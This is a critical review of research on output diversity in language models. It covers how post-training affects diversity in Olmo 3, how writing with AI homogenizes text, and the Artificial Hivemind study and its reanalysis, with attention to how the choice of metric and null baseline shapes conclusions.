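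The formula gives quality a lot of influence. Two mediocre stories with quality 0.5 and similarity 0.2 have an effective distance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. Two good stories with quality 0.9 and similarity 0.6 have a distance of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.32, although they are much more alike. If the researchers had instead used quality only as a cutoff, accepting every story that scored at least 0.4, the mediocre pair would have had the larger distance, 0.8 compared with 0.4.

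The result is weaker for stories than for programs. The story result depends on one language model's ratings, and the paper's scores for individual models don't show a consistent gain in effective diversity from SFT to preference tuning.

### Tracing the loss through training

Preference tuning may be blamed for a loss of diversity that happened earlier in training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarisation, code, mathematics and stories, and generated 16 outputs per prompt.

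The versions followed three routes from the same base model:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning by two other models.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. They started from the Think model after SFT and then trained on another 2.2 million examples from more varied sources.
- **RL-Zero** models went straight from the base model to RL, without SFT or DPO.

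The table shows how much of the base model's embedding diversity remained after each stage, averaged over all tasks. The embedding score is the mean cosine distance under all-mpnet-base, an encoder that gives unrelated sentences a similarity close to 0.

| Route | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

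In the Think models, nearly all the loss of diversity occurred during SFT, before any preference tuning. In the Instruct models, DPO removed more than a third of the diversity remaining after SFT. According to the abstract, Think models collapse more overall, but on this average they kept slightly more diversity than the Instruct models.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths to the training examples and recommend using examples from more than two models. The comparison supports this only weakly. The Instruct route started from a Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, so its SFT stage raised diversity from the remaining 38% to 62%. The two sets of examples also differed in many ways besides the number of models that wrote them, such as whether they included reasoning.

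The RL-Zero models kept most of their diversity but correctly answered just 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

The researchers also tested whether the reasoning format itself limits diversity by making the Think models answer without reasoning. Accuracy dropped on harder tasks, but embedding diversity recovered on almost no tasks, so the loss of diversity seems to come from what the models learned during training. Stories were a small exception, with the average distance rising by 0.046.

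### Varied words, similar embeddings

The Olmo results also depend on the measure. In stories, the final Think model's n-gram score was more than three times the base model's, but its embedding distance was less than half that of the base model.

| Measure, 16 stories per prompt | Base model | Final Think model |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram diversity (EAD) | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.20 |
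| Vendi score | 6.9 | about 2.6 |

The two embedding measures use the same encoder, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Karouzos and colleagues go too far, at least for stories, when they conclude that such models use varied wording to express identical content. The Think model's stories had an NLI score of 1.12, and any score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications. They also describe the stories as logically distinct.

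Differences in quality may explain part of the pattern. A judge preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. If the base model often strayed from the prompt, its stories would be further apart in the embedding space without containing better ideas. The researchers also sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. A low temperature can make a base model repeat phrases, which might partly explain its low n-gram score.

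The direction of the n-gram result differs between studies. RLHF lowered EAD for summaries in Kirk et al., while preference tuning lowered it for programs but raised it for stories in Shypula et al. Both studies start from an SFT model, whereas the Olmo comparison starts from the base model. A claim that training changed diversity is therefore incomplete without the starting model, the task and the measure.

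On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested subjects, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's embedding diversity, but its NLI score stayed above 1, while the Instruct model's fell below 1. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the Think model's answers express several points of view in similar language or are simply inconsistent.

Mathematics is a clearer example of an embedding missing a difference. When the Think model skipped its reasoning on GSM8K, its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points and its NLI score rose from 0.70 to 0.87, but its embedding diversity stayed the same. The researchers attribute the higher NLI score to a greater variety of wrong answers. An encoder can produce almost identical embeddings for two solutions that end in different numbers, even when one is right and the other is wrong.

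### How much of the loss was mistakes

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared how much embedding diversity fell among all outputs with how much it fell among correct ones. If diversity fell only because the model stopped making mistakes, the correct outputs should be as varied as before.

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
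| Mathematics, three sets | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | less than 10% |

Fewer mistakes therefore explain most of the loss of diversity on HumanEval but little of it on IFEval. On GSM8K, about 8.5 of the base model's 16 solutions per problem were correct, and those correct solutions had a Vendi score of 1.7. The final Think and Instruct models generally scored 1.3 to 1.6 on the checkable tasks other than IFEval. The Think model had about 15 correct solutions per GSM8K problem, and larger samples tend to raise the Vendi score, so diversity on that task may have narrowed somewhat more than the scores suggest.

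Despite the HumanEval result, the correct programs may have become less varied in some ways. These tasks specify what a program must do, so correct programs should behave alike and differ only in method. The main encoder was built for ordinary sentences and may miss these differences. The researchers also compared syntax trees and found an average distance of 0.53 between the Think model's correct programs on HumanEval. They contrast this with 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models, but that figure comes from MBPP, so the gap may partly reflect the different tasks.

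They also tested whether diversity is useful. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several solutions and choose the most frequent answer. On a set of algebra problems, two models were each about 49% accurate, but the one with twice the embedding diversity among correct solutions gained 15% from this method, compared with 7% for the other. But different wordings of the same correct answer can't change which answer is most frequent, so the larger gain more likely came from how the wrong answers were distributed. The result is therefore only indirect evidence that the embedding score measures something useful.

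The importance of the task fits Jain's (2025) argument in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that the apparent trade-off between diversity and quality may result from defining both without regard to the task.

### Measuring the probabilities directly

Researchers can also measure diversity from the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), without comparing finished outputs. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes this token-level diversity from the diversity of complete outputs and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

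Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, propose a measure called canopy entropy. It adds up the model's uncertainty at every step, including its uncertainty about when to stop, and averages the total over possible outputs. The exponential of this number is an effective number of complete outputs. It separates into two parts:

canopy entropy = uncertainty about length + uncertainty about the text once the length is known

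A model can be more predictable at every step and still have more possible outputs if it writes longer ones, because the number of choices multiplies with each step. A model that chooses evenly between two tokens at each of 10 steps can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outputs, while a model with an effective 1.5 choices at each of 20 steps can produce about 1.5²⁰ = 3,325.

Cheng, Tian and Xu compared base and fine-tuned models on sentence completion, mathematics, code and stories. Fine-tuning generally reduced uncertainty, by an amount that depended on the task. In base models, longer outputs often had less uncertainty per token, and fine-tuning mostly shifted this relationship in the positive direction. Fine-tuning also nearly tripled the correlation between uncertainty per token and semantic diversity, after the researchers controlled for model family, task, prompt and length. They conclude that fine-tuned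 models turn uncertainty into differences of meaning more efficiently.

A fine-tuned model could show a stronger correlation between uncertainty and meaning than its base model while producing fewer ideas, so a stronger correlation does not mean more diversity. Canopy entropy also counts two wordings of one idea as separate outputs, so the semantic part of the finding depends on a separate measure that can distinguish a new idea from a new wording.

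## Homogenization in AI-assisted stories and AI-written teaching materials

People who write with a model that gives similar outputs may start to write more like one another. Researchers test this by giving some writers an AI assistant, leaving others to work alone, and comparing how similar the texts are within each group. The best-known early experiments relied on one or two kinds of similarity score. Two studies from 2026 used more, and their results show how much the size of the effect depends on which score is used.

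### Two early experiments

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics, such as whether colleges should pay athletes. Each writer wrote some essays alone, some with GPT-3, and some with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback. When using a model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations. The models contributed about a third of the text.

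The researchers averaged each essay's similarity to the other essays on the same topic from the same group. They measured similarity with BERTScore and with ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. They compared the full essays with each other, and did the same for lists of key points that a language model had extracted from them.

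| Texts and measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full essays, ROUGE-L | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.162 |
| Full essays, BERTScore | 0.604 | 0.613 | 0.632 |
| Key points, ROUGE-L | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Key points, BERTScore | 0.631 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than solo essays in all four rows, while GPT-3 made no significant difference. The results for individual topics depended more on the measure. For key points, InstructGPT essays differed significantly from solo essays on five topics under ROUGE-L and four under BERTScore, but only two topics were significant under both. Each group had only ten essays per topic, so some of this disagreement is probably noise.

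The extra similarity came mainly from text that InstructGPT had written. The five-word phrases it repeated most often tended to echo the assigned question, such as "on animal welfare when humans", which occurred 12 times. Part of the measured similarity may therefore reflect the question's wording rather than a shared argument.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) studied 293 people who each wrote an eight-sentence adventure story. Some could request one story idea from GPT-4, some could request up to five, and the rest had no help. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more novel, but they were also more alike.

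The similarity score is the cosine between a story's embedding and the average embedding of all other stories in its group, multiplied by 100. It rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and by 0.72 with up to five. Doshi and Hauser also express these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among unaided stories, which was 8.1 points. Later papers sometimes misreport the first figure as a 10.7% rise in similarity. The range depends on just two stories, the most and least typical.

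A story's cosine with the average of the other stories is usually higher than the cosines between pairs of stories. In a large group where every pair has a cosine of s, the cosine with the average is about √s, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.91 with the average corresponds to a rise from 0.81 to about 0.83 between pairs. Because the two scores are so closely related, agreement between them adds little evidence. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) used both scores on product ideas and found AI-generated ideas less diverse than human ones in every comparison.

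The design of the story experiment may explain much of its result, because every idea on a given topic came from the same prompt. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) ran one of the original prompts 30 times and found an average cosine similarity of 0.91 between the resulting plots. They also had a model write plots as ten different characters. The average similarity was 0.87 between plots by the same character and 0.83 between plots by different characters. Writers who received these plots produced stories about as varied as those of people working alone.

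### A set of measures fixed in advance

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, gave people more freedom and gave some of them an incentive to be original. In one experiment, 200 people each wrote a story of about 300 words. In the other, 400 people each wrote a short sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could chat with GPT-5 mini as they wrote, and had to use it at least once. The instructions promised half the participants a bonus for originality and the other half one for technical quality, making four conditions of 50 people each for stories and 100 each for pitches.

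The researchers preregistered seven encoders and four kinds of word-based score as their measures. They included three of the encoders, Style-Embedding, STAR and ByT5, because these might capture style more than content.

Jo and Raghavan also changed the significance test. One unusual story lowers the average similarity score of every other writer in its group, so the scores are not independent. Padmakumar and He's t-tests on similarity treated such scores as independent, which tends to overstate certainty. Jo and Raghavan instead recalculated the result with each participant left out in turn and estimated the uncertainty from how much the result changed.

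The table shows the score of AI-assisted texts minus the score of unaided texts. A positive number means AI-assisted texts were more alike, except in the last row, where it means they were more diverse. Bold marks a loss of diversity that is significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | Stories, quality bonus | Stories, originality bonus | Pitches, quality bonus | Pitches, originality bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
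| all-MiniLM | **0.062** | **0.043** | **0.117** | 0.030 |
| all-mpnet-base | **0.076** | 0.043 | **0.098** | 0.020 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | **0.027** | −0.005 | **0.106** | **0.034** |
| EmbeddingGemma | **0.044** | **0.031** | **0.060** | 0.020 |
| Style-Embedding | **0.164** | −0.033 | **0.202** | **0.186** |
| STAR | **0.067** | **0.059** | **0.072** | **0.052** |
| ByT5 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.001 | **0.020** |
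| BLEU | 0.001 | −0.001 | **0.052** | **0.033** |
| ROUGE-L | 0.002 | −0.003 | **0.064** | **0.034** |
| Compression ratio | −0.100 | −0.083 | 0.012 | −0.011 |
| Share of different word pairs | 0.083 | 0.095 | −0.003 | 0.010 |

When the bonus was for quality, AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike in both tasks, as measured by six of the seven encoders. The word-based scores showed no loss of diversity in stories. In pitches, BLEU and ROUGE-L did show a loss, perhaps because everyone had to describe the same camera in at most 125 words.

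Jo and Raghavan write that the word-based effects in stories virtually disappeared as people edited the AI's drafts. This is true of BLEU, but the effect on compression ratio reversed. In the originality group, the AI's first drafts had a ratio 0.082 higher than unaided stories, meaning they were more repetitive. The final stories had a ratio 0.083 lower than unaided stories. The tests could detect only a loss of diversity, so they could not show whether this apparent gain was significant.

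One possible explanation is that the last two measures in the table also count repetition within a single text. An assistant that removes repeated phrases from each story can improve these scores even if different people's stories become more alike. BLEU and ROUGE-L only compare one text with another.

How much the originality bonus appeared to help also depends on the measure. Among people using AI, the bonus made pitches significantly more diverse under six of the seven encoders, but had no significant effect on stories. In an exploratory analysis of the pitches, Jo and Raghavan estimated that the bonus removed 79% of the AI's homogenizing effect under all-mpnet-base and 8% under Style-Embedding, with wide margins of error. Stories did not show the same split between style encoders and general ones.

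Registering the measures prevents a researcher from running all eleven and publishing only the one that gives the preferred answer. If AI had no effect and the measures were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. The real chance is lower because the measures overlap, but it is still above 5%.

A fixed list of measures does not settle which ones deserve the most weight. Jo and Raghavan reported the word-based results but set them aside for the rest of their discussion of diversity because they were more interested in style and narrative. That preference is reasonable, and readers can check it against the full results. A stricter plan would also state in advance what to conclude if the encoders and the word-based scores disagree.

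*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes a broader method called multiverse analysis. The researcher lists every decision that could reasonably have gone another way, removes invalid combinations, and runs the analysis for each remaining combination. For text diversity, these decisions could include how to group the texts and whether to cut them to equal length.

### Masking names, numbers and quotations

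Some differences between texts are trivial whichever measure one uses, such as when two mathematics problems differ only in their numbers. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such differences before comparing teaching materials written by people with those written by six language models. The human texts were 1,477 problems from one mathematics curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 teachers on student essays.

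In the mathematics problems, the researchers replaced names, labels, variables and numbers with placeholders such as "[whole_number]". In the feedback, they did the same with quotations from the essay and any suggested rewrites or additions. A comment that "assitance" should be "assistance" became "Check spelling: [quote] should be [rewrite]". Without this masking, a model that wrote this comment about fifty misspelled words would seem to have given fifty different pieces of advice.

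Shared topic words can make texts look more alike than they are. Comments on essays about driverless cars may all mention cars even if they give different advice. Tan and colleagues compared texts only within the same mathematics unit or writing assignment, so people and models had similar topic words available. This reduces the problem, but a model that repeats words from the assignment more often than teachers do would still look more repetitive, because the masks covered topic words only inside quotations and suggested text.

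The researchers first removed texts that were unclear, wrong or irrelevant. For each unit or assignment, they then calculated Self-BLEU and the average cosine similarity under OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, using equal numbers of human and model texts. The last two columns below show how far the six models' similarity scores exceeded the human score.

| Texts and measure | Human score, original | Human score, masked | Models' excess, original | Models' excess, masked |
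|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Self-BLEU | 0.394 | 0.602 | 73–136% | 25–56% |
| Mathematics, cosine | 0.347 | 0.479 | 41–112% | 17–60% |
| Feedback, Self-BLEU | 0.270 | 0.318 | 45–98% | 66–105% |
| Feedback, cosine | 0.246 | 0.257 | 27–50% | 48–59% |

Models were more repetitive than people in every comparison. Tan and colleagues emphasise the last row, where masking widened the gap for all six models. They conclude that superficial variation accounted for more of the models' apparent diversity than of the teachers'.

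In mathematics, by contrast, masking narrowed the relative gap for every model under both measures. For GPT-5.2, the excess in Self-BLEU fell from 116% to 46%. By the same reasoning, the human problems got more of their measured diversity from names and numbers than the models' problems did. Even for feedback, the relative gap in Self-BLEU narrowed slightly for four of the six models.

Some of these changes may come from the placeholders. The software that prepared the texts for Self-BLEU would usually split "[whole_number]" into three pieces: an opening bracket, a label and a closing bracket. The score counts sequences of up to three pieces, so a single shared placeholder can produce a full three-piece match between two unrelated problems. GPT-5.2's original Self-BLEU of 0.852 was also close to the maximum of 1, so it had less room to rise than the human score.

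Masking also can't show whether two problems ask students to do the same kind of work. Tan and colleagues therefore had a language model label the type of task in each problem. Simple computation made up about 49% of the human-written problems and 81% of the models'. Less than 1% of the models' problems asked students to analyse someone's reasoning, and less than 1% asked them to connect two representations, such as an equation and a graph.

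Asking for variety improved the similarity scores more than the range of tasks. When the researchers asked Gemini 3.5 Flash for 20 problems reflecting diverse instructional values, its masked problems were as diverse as the human-written curriculum by both scores, with 0.600 on Self-BLEU and 0.464 on cosine, compared with 0.602 and 0.479 for the curriculum. But across the models, prompts of this kind reduced the share of computation only to 64% and left analysis and connection almost as rare as before. These shares combine several models, so Gemini's own range of tasks may have improved more.

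### Groups of people and samples from a model

When a study randomly assigns people to write with or without AI, the two groups are similar at the start, so the unaided group shows how alike the texts would have been without AI. Many studies of models alone have no such baseline. The teaching study compares models with people, but the two worked under different conditions. The human-written problems in the curriculum came from the ends of many individual lessons, while the models received the same summary of the whole unit each time. This difference probably accounts for some of the gap in mathematics.

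People also know different things. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give the example of a birdwatcher who suggests a hiking app that follows bird migrations. Each of a hundred people has a different background to draw on, whereas new chats with one model all draw on the same distribution of answers. A fair comparison would also need to include how varied a hundred ideas from one person are.

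How much AI assistance homogenizes a group's writing depends on how many people keep the model's text. Jo and Raghavan found that most participants kept either a lot of it or very little. Stories by participants who kept little were about as diverse as those by people who worked alone, although participants who kept little may also have differed in other ways from those who kept a lot. If a share p of writers keep the model's text, both writers have kept it in p² of the pairs. This is 25% of pairs when half the writers keep it and 81% when 90% do. An experiment in which many people ignore the AI can therefore show a small average effect even if heavy users' texts are very similar.

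Differences in wording can also distort the comparison. Deng and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.37 between two people's suggestions about eating more fruit and vegetables. A model's two product ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. An embedding may therefore exaggerate how much more varied people's ideas are.

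The same problem affects AI-assisted writing, because an assistant can make everyone's sentences similar in style without changing their ideas. Jo and Raghavan interpret the encoder results for stories as a sign that narrative structure and style stayed more uniform even after people varied the wording. But none of their measures counts distinct plots, so the stories may have been alike mainly in style.

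Deng and colleagues classify each product idea along three dimensions instead of using embeddings. When they gave GPT-4o a different ordinary persona in each session and told it to draft short titles, make them more distinct, and then write out the ideas, its ideas were by this measure more diverse than people's.

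## The Artificial Hivemind study and its reanalysis

A similarity score is evidence of convergence only when it is compared with a *null*, the similarity expected without convergence. In experiments on AI-assisted writing, the null comes from people who write without AI. Studies that look only at models need a different null, and the dispute about the best-known of these studies centres on which one to use.

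In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported that language models repeat themselves and one another when they answer open-ended requests. The study won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, according to the lead author's school, the University of Washington's Allen School (2026). In a reanalysis published in September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues found much of the same repetition but concluded that the evidence did not establish a hivemind.

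### Similarity within and between models

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to search WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, for requests with many acceptable answers, such as one for a joke about electric vehicles or a new smartwatch feature. This produced about 26,000 requests. For the main tests, they chose 100 and had more than 70 models answer each 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. The headline results cover 25 models, generally the largest or strongest of each family.

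The researchers embedded the responses with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and averaged the cosine similarity between a model's responses to the same prompt. The average was above 0.8 for 79% of model and prompt combinations. As a baseline, they paired responses at random from the whole collection, and these pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

The 79% depends partly on which models are included. The figure is 70% across all the models in the paper's appendix and 20% for Qwen2-0.5B. This small model's variety is not necessarily an advantage, because small models make more mistakes, which can raise a diversity score, and the study did not measure quality.

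Responses from different models were also similar. In the main results, the average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, from different companies, averaged 0.81 with each other, compared with 0.86 and 0.88 for each model with itself. Some models shared whole phrases, and two Qwen models returned the same motto. Jiang and colleagues warned that combining several models may therefore add less variety than people expect.

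Paraphrasing the prompts only slightly reduced the similarity between responses. The researchers wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 prompts and gave them to 42 models. The average similarity was 0.82 between responses to the same wording and 0.78 between responses to different wordings.

They also tried min-p sampling, which discards words much less likely than the most likely one and so allows a higher temperature. They reported that 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, and concluded that a general remedy would require developers to train models differently.

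The study's most famous figure shows 1,250 metaphors about time, 50 from each of the 25 models. The researchers reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and described "just two primary clusters", one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### Why responses to one prompt are alike

Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the original responses of 43 open models from Jiang and colleagues and analysed the responses to 50 of the prompts. Pairs of responses to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, which matches the original baseline. Such a pair might be an introduction to an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen.

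Almost any two sensible answers to the same question would be more similar than that, whether people or models wrote them, because they would share a topic, a language and probably some vocabulary. The original baseline therefore shows that models stay on topic, but it can't show whether they have converged on the same ideas.

The reanalysis uses a stricter null, the similarity of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. To find such pairs, the researchers clustered the embeddings for all 50 prompts and compared responses from different clusters. For 15 prompts, they also had the language model Claude Fable 5 read 100 responses per prompt and assign each to one core idea, without using embeddings.

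| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | not reported | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt and model, min-p sampling (Jiang and colleagues) | not reported | 81% | 61% |

A similarity of 0.8 is fairly common even among responses with different ideas, although it looks very unusual compared with the first row. Some convergence remains, because the original pairs exceed 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as pairs from different clusters and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different labelled ideas.

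A rough calculation shows how much the null can change the interpretation. Suppose responses with the same idea have an average similarity of 0.90, and all responses to a prompt average 0.80. If responses with different ideas averaged 0.11, then (0.80 − 0.11) / (0.90 − 0.11), or 87%, of the pairs would have to share an idea. If responses with different ideas averaged 0.70, the share would be (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70), or 50%, the same as if the responses were split evenly between two ideas.

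### How far to trust the stricter null

The estimate that the original pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often is rough, because it may compare prompt averages with individual pairs. Jiang and colleagues call the 61% a share of response pairs, but they took it from a chart that seems to follow the design of their main one, which counts prompts by the average similarity of their responses.

Both responses in each original pair also come from the same model, while the different-idea pairs are drawn from a pool of 43 models, so most of them probably combine two models. Two responses from the same model may share habits of phrasing and layout even if their ideas differ, so some of the remaining gap could reflect the model's style. The average similarities between different models avoid this problem. The lowest, 0.71, is no higher than the level for different-idea pairs, but the 0.81 between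 DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o is well above it.

The stricter null could also be too high. If the labels or clusters split one idea into two, some pairs that share an idea count as different and raise the median. For 34 of the 50 prompts, the first clustering method gave unusable results, so Schaeffer and colleagues used another method that always made five clusters. When they tried three or eight clusters instead, the overall median stayed between 0.715 and 0.728. All these clusters come from the same embeddings as the similarity scores, so the labelled ideas are the more independent check.

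The level for different ideas also varied across prompts, from 0.26 to 0.90 with the clusters. Some requests leave little room for variety. One of the dataset's examples of an open-ended request asks for a paraphrase of a sentence about a web domain, and every correct answer must say the same thing. When Jiang and colleagues asked people how many reasonable answers the requests allowed, 19% of the replies were "fewer than 3". A single threshold of 0.8 is therefore too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others. A fairer test would compare each prompt's responses with a null for that prompt.

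The null matters less when the goal is only to rank models by how repetitive they are on the same prompts. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) uses the original 100 prompts, sampling settings and encoder to compare successive training stages of two model families. The similarity that comes from answering the same prompt affects every stage, so it can't by itself explain a change between stages, though a change in style could.

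### Individual pairs

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how well cosine similarity predicts whether two responses express the same idea. For the typical prompt, a randomly chosen pair that shared a labelled idea had a higher similarity 73% of the time than a randomly chosen pair that did not, where guessing would give 50%. The embedding contains some information about ideas, but cosine similarity still ranks many pairs with different ideas above pairs with the same idea.

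*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes one pair of responses from the original dataset. Both responses give an example of a linear graph, and they have a similarity of 0.852 under the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Three people rated the pair's similarity from 1 to 5, and their average ratings were 2 overall, 3 for meaning and 1 for form. Both responses describe a path, but their definitions of a linear graph are incompatible. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

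### Eight models among the fifty most similar responses

Jiang and colleagues measured convergence between models in another way. For each prompt, they pooled the 25 models' 1,250 responses, selected the 50 most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8. They argue that if each model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model.

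Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how many models would be represented under complete mixing. If 50 responses were drawn at random from the pool, the chance that a particular model had written none of them would be about 0.125, so the expected number of models would be 25 × (1 − 0.125) = 21.9. The observed number, 8, is closer to complete separation between models than to complete mixing.

However, neither extreme is a realistic baseline. Choosing the most similar responses favours near-copies, which often come from a single model, so even models with exactly the same range of ideas could score well below 21.9. Interpreting the 8 would require the score for 25 writers known to think independently.

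### What the metaphors compare time to

The claim about two clusters of metaphors is easier to check because anyone can read the metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and examined 2,150 of the original responses. They used Claude Fable 5 to record every *vehicle* in each response, the thing the metaphor compares time to.

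| Vehicle or measure | New responses | Original responses |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| Thief | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| River, among responses with only one vehicle | 85.1% | 92.0% |
| Effective number of vehicles | 6.23 | 7.11 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some responses contain several metaphors. As a check, a language model did a second reading of 100 responses from each set. The two readings agreed about whether a river was present for all 100 of the new responses and 98 of the original ones.

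The description of two clusters is wrong because the weaver metaphor is rare and not even the second most common. But the original responses are more concentrated than two clusters would suggest, with nine out of ten using the same metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this concentration, but they object that the description implies the models had only two metaphors, when they also produced many rare ones.

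Those alternatives come mostly from a few models. In the new set, 132 responses offered several metaphors to choose from, all from 5 of the 15 models. Of the 37 metaphor vehicles in the set, 26 appeared only in those responses. When a response gives just one metaphor, it is usually a river.

The menus also distort the effective number of vehicles, which is higher for the original responses than for the new ones even though the river is more dominant in the original set. One model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote long lists of ideas, and its 50 responses contained 37% of the vehicles recorded in the original set. Without that model, the effective number falls from 7.11 to 2.05. In the new set, it falls from 6.23 to 1.86 if we count only responses with one metaphor.

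Whether river metaphors count as one idea depends on whether one compares the image or the point it makes. The labels also recorded what each response said about time, for example that no one can hold on to a moment. The new river metaphors made 49 different points, with an effective number of about 15. These responses are therefore collapsed in their choice of image, but less so in what they say about time.

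### Counting clusters instead of reading

Schaeffer and colleagues also clustered the embeddings with three standard methods. On the new time metaphors, the methods found 31, 11 and 14 clusters, far more than the two in the original description. But about four in five of these responses contain a river, so many of the clusters probably separate different wordings of that metaphor or different points about it. Counting each cluster as a separate idea would therefore greatly overestimate the variety.

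The clusters in the original responses are even harder to interpret. In samples of 750 responses, the size of the new set, one method found 16 to 18 clusters, but the other two found one to three. The researchers attribute this to less detailed structure in the embeddings, since the method that found the most clusters never came close to two. The choice of clustering method can therefore decide whether the two-cluster description seems right, so the labels are much better evidence against it.

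The original plot was also misleading because a two-dimensional plot of this kind captures only 18 to 19% of the variation in the original responses. Groups that are separate in the full embedding space can therefore overlap in the plot.

Time was also a topic unusually likely to show collapse. Of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues chose in advance, it ranked second for how concentrated the ideas in the responses were. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the labelled responses about time but only 23% of those about nature.

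Across the twelve topics, the ranking by ideas agreed moderately with the ranking by embeddings, with a correlation of 0.61 to 0.68 for the share of the most common idea, but some topics changed places. In the pooled responses of all models, metaphors about travel were more varied than those about hope by mean embedding distance (0.35 versus 0.32) but less varied by ideas, since the most common idea made up 42% of the travel responses and only 24% of those about hope. Each percentage comes from two samples of 100 responses, so small differences between topics may be due to chance.

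### Asking for an original metaphor

Jiang and colleagues had changed the sampling method and paraphrased the prompts, but had not asked for more originality. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five ways of asking for it. One asked for "a creative metaphor", another told the model to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose, and a third told it to act as a poet known for startling imagery. All 15 models answered each version 50 times for each of the twelve topics.

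One of the scores was the *effective rank*, which measures how many directions the embeddings vary in. The researchers subtract the average embedding and find the independent directions in which the rest varies. If pᵢ is the share of the variance in direction i, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Effective rank uses the formula for an effective number, with directions in place of classes. It does not depend on the size of the variation. If every embedding moved ten times closer to the average, the effective rank would stay the same, even though the responses would be much more alike.

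The table compares the plain request with the poet request, which had the largest effect on pooled diversity. The figures are averages over the twelve topics.

| Measure | Plain request | Poet request |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, within one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank, all models pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Mean embedding distance, all models pooled | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |
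| Most common idea, share of all labelled responses | 39% | 18% |
| Most common idea, share of classifiable responses | 48% | 34% |

The pooled effective rank almost tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose by only 19%, which was not statistically significant. A researcher who relied on effective rank would have reported a large increase in diversity. Longer responses do not explain the result, since the poet request produced the shortest ones.

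The count of ideas also has a serious limitation, because it includes only ideas that appeared in at least 10 of the 100 labelled responses for a topic. The labeller marked responses without such an idea as unclassifiable. Their share rose from 20% with the plain request to between 39% and 45% with the two reworded requests whose responses the researchers labelled. The unclassifiable responses might contain many new ideas that each occurred only a few times, or striking images with no clear idea.

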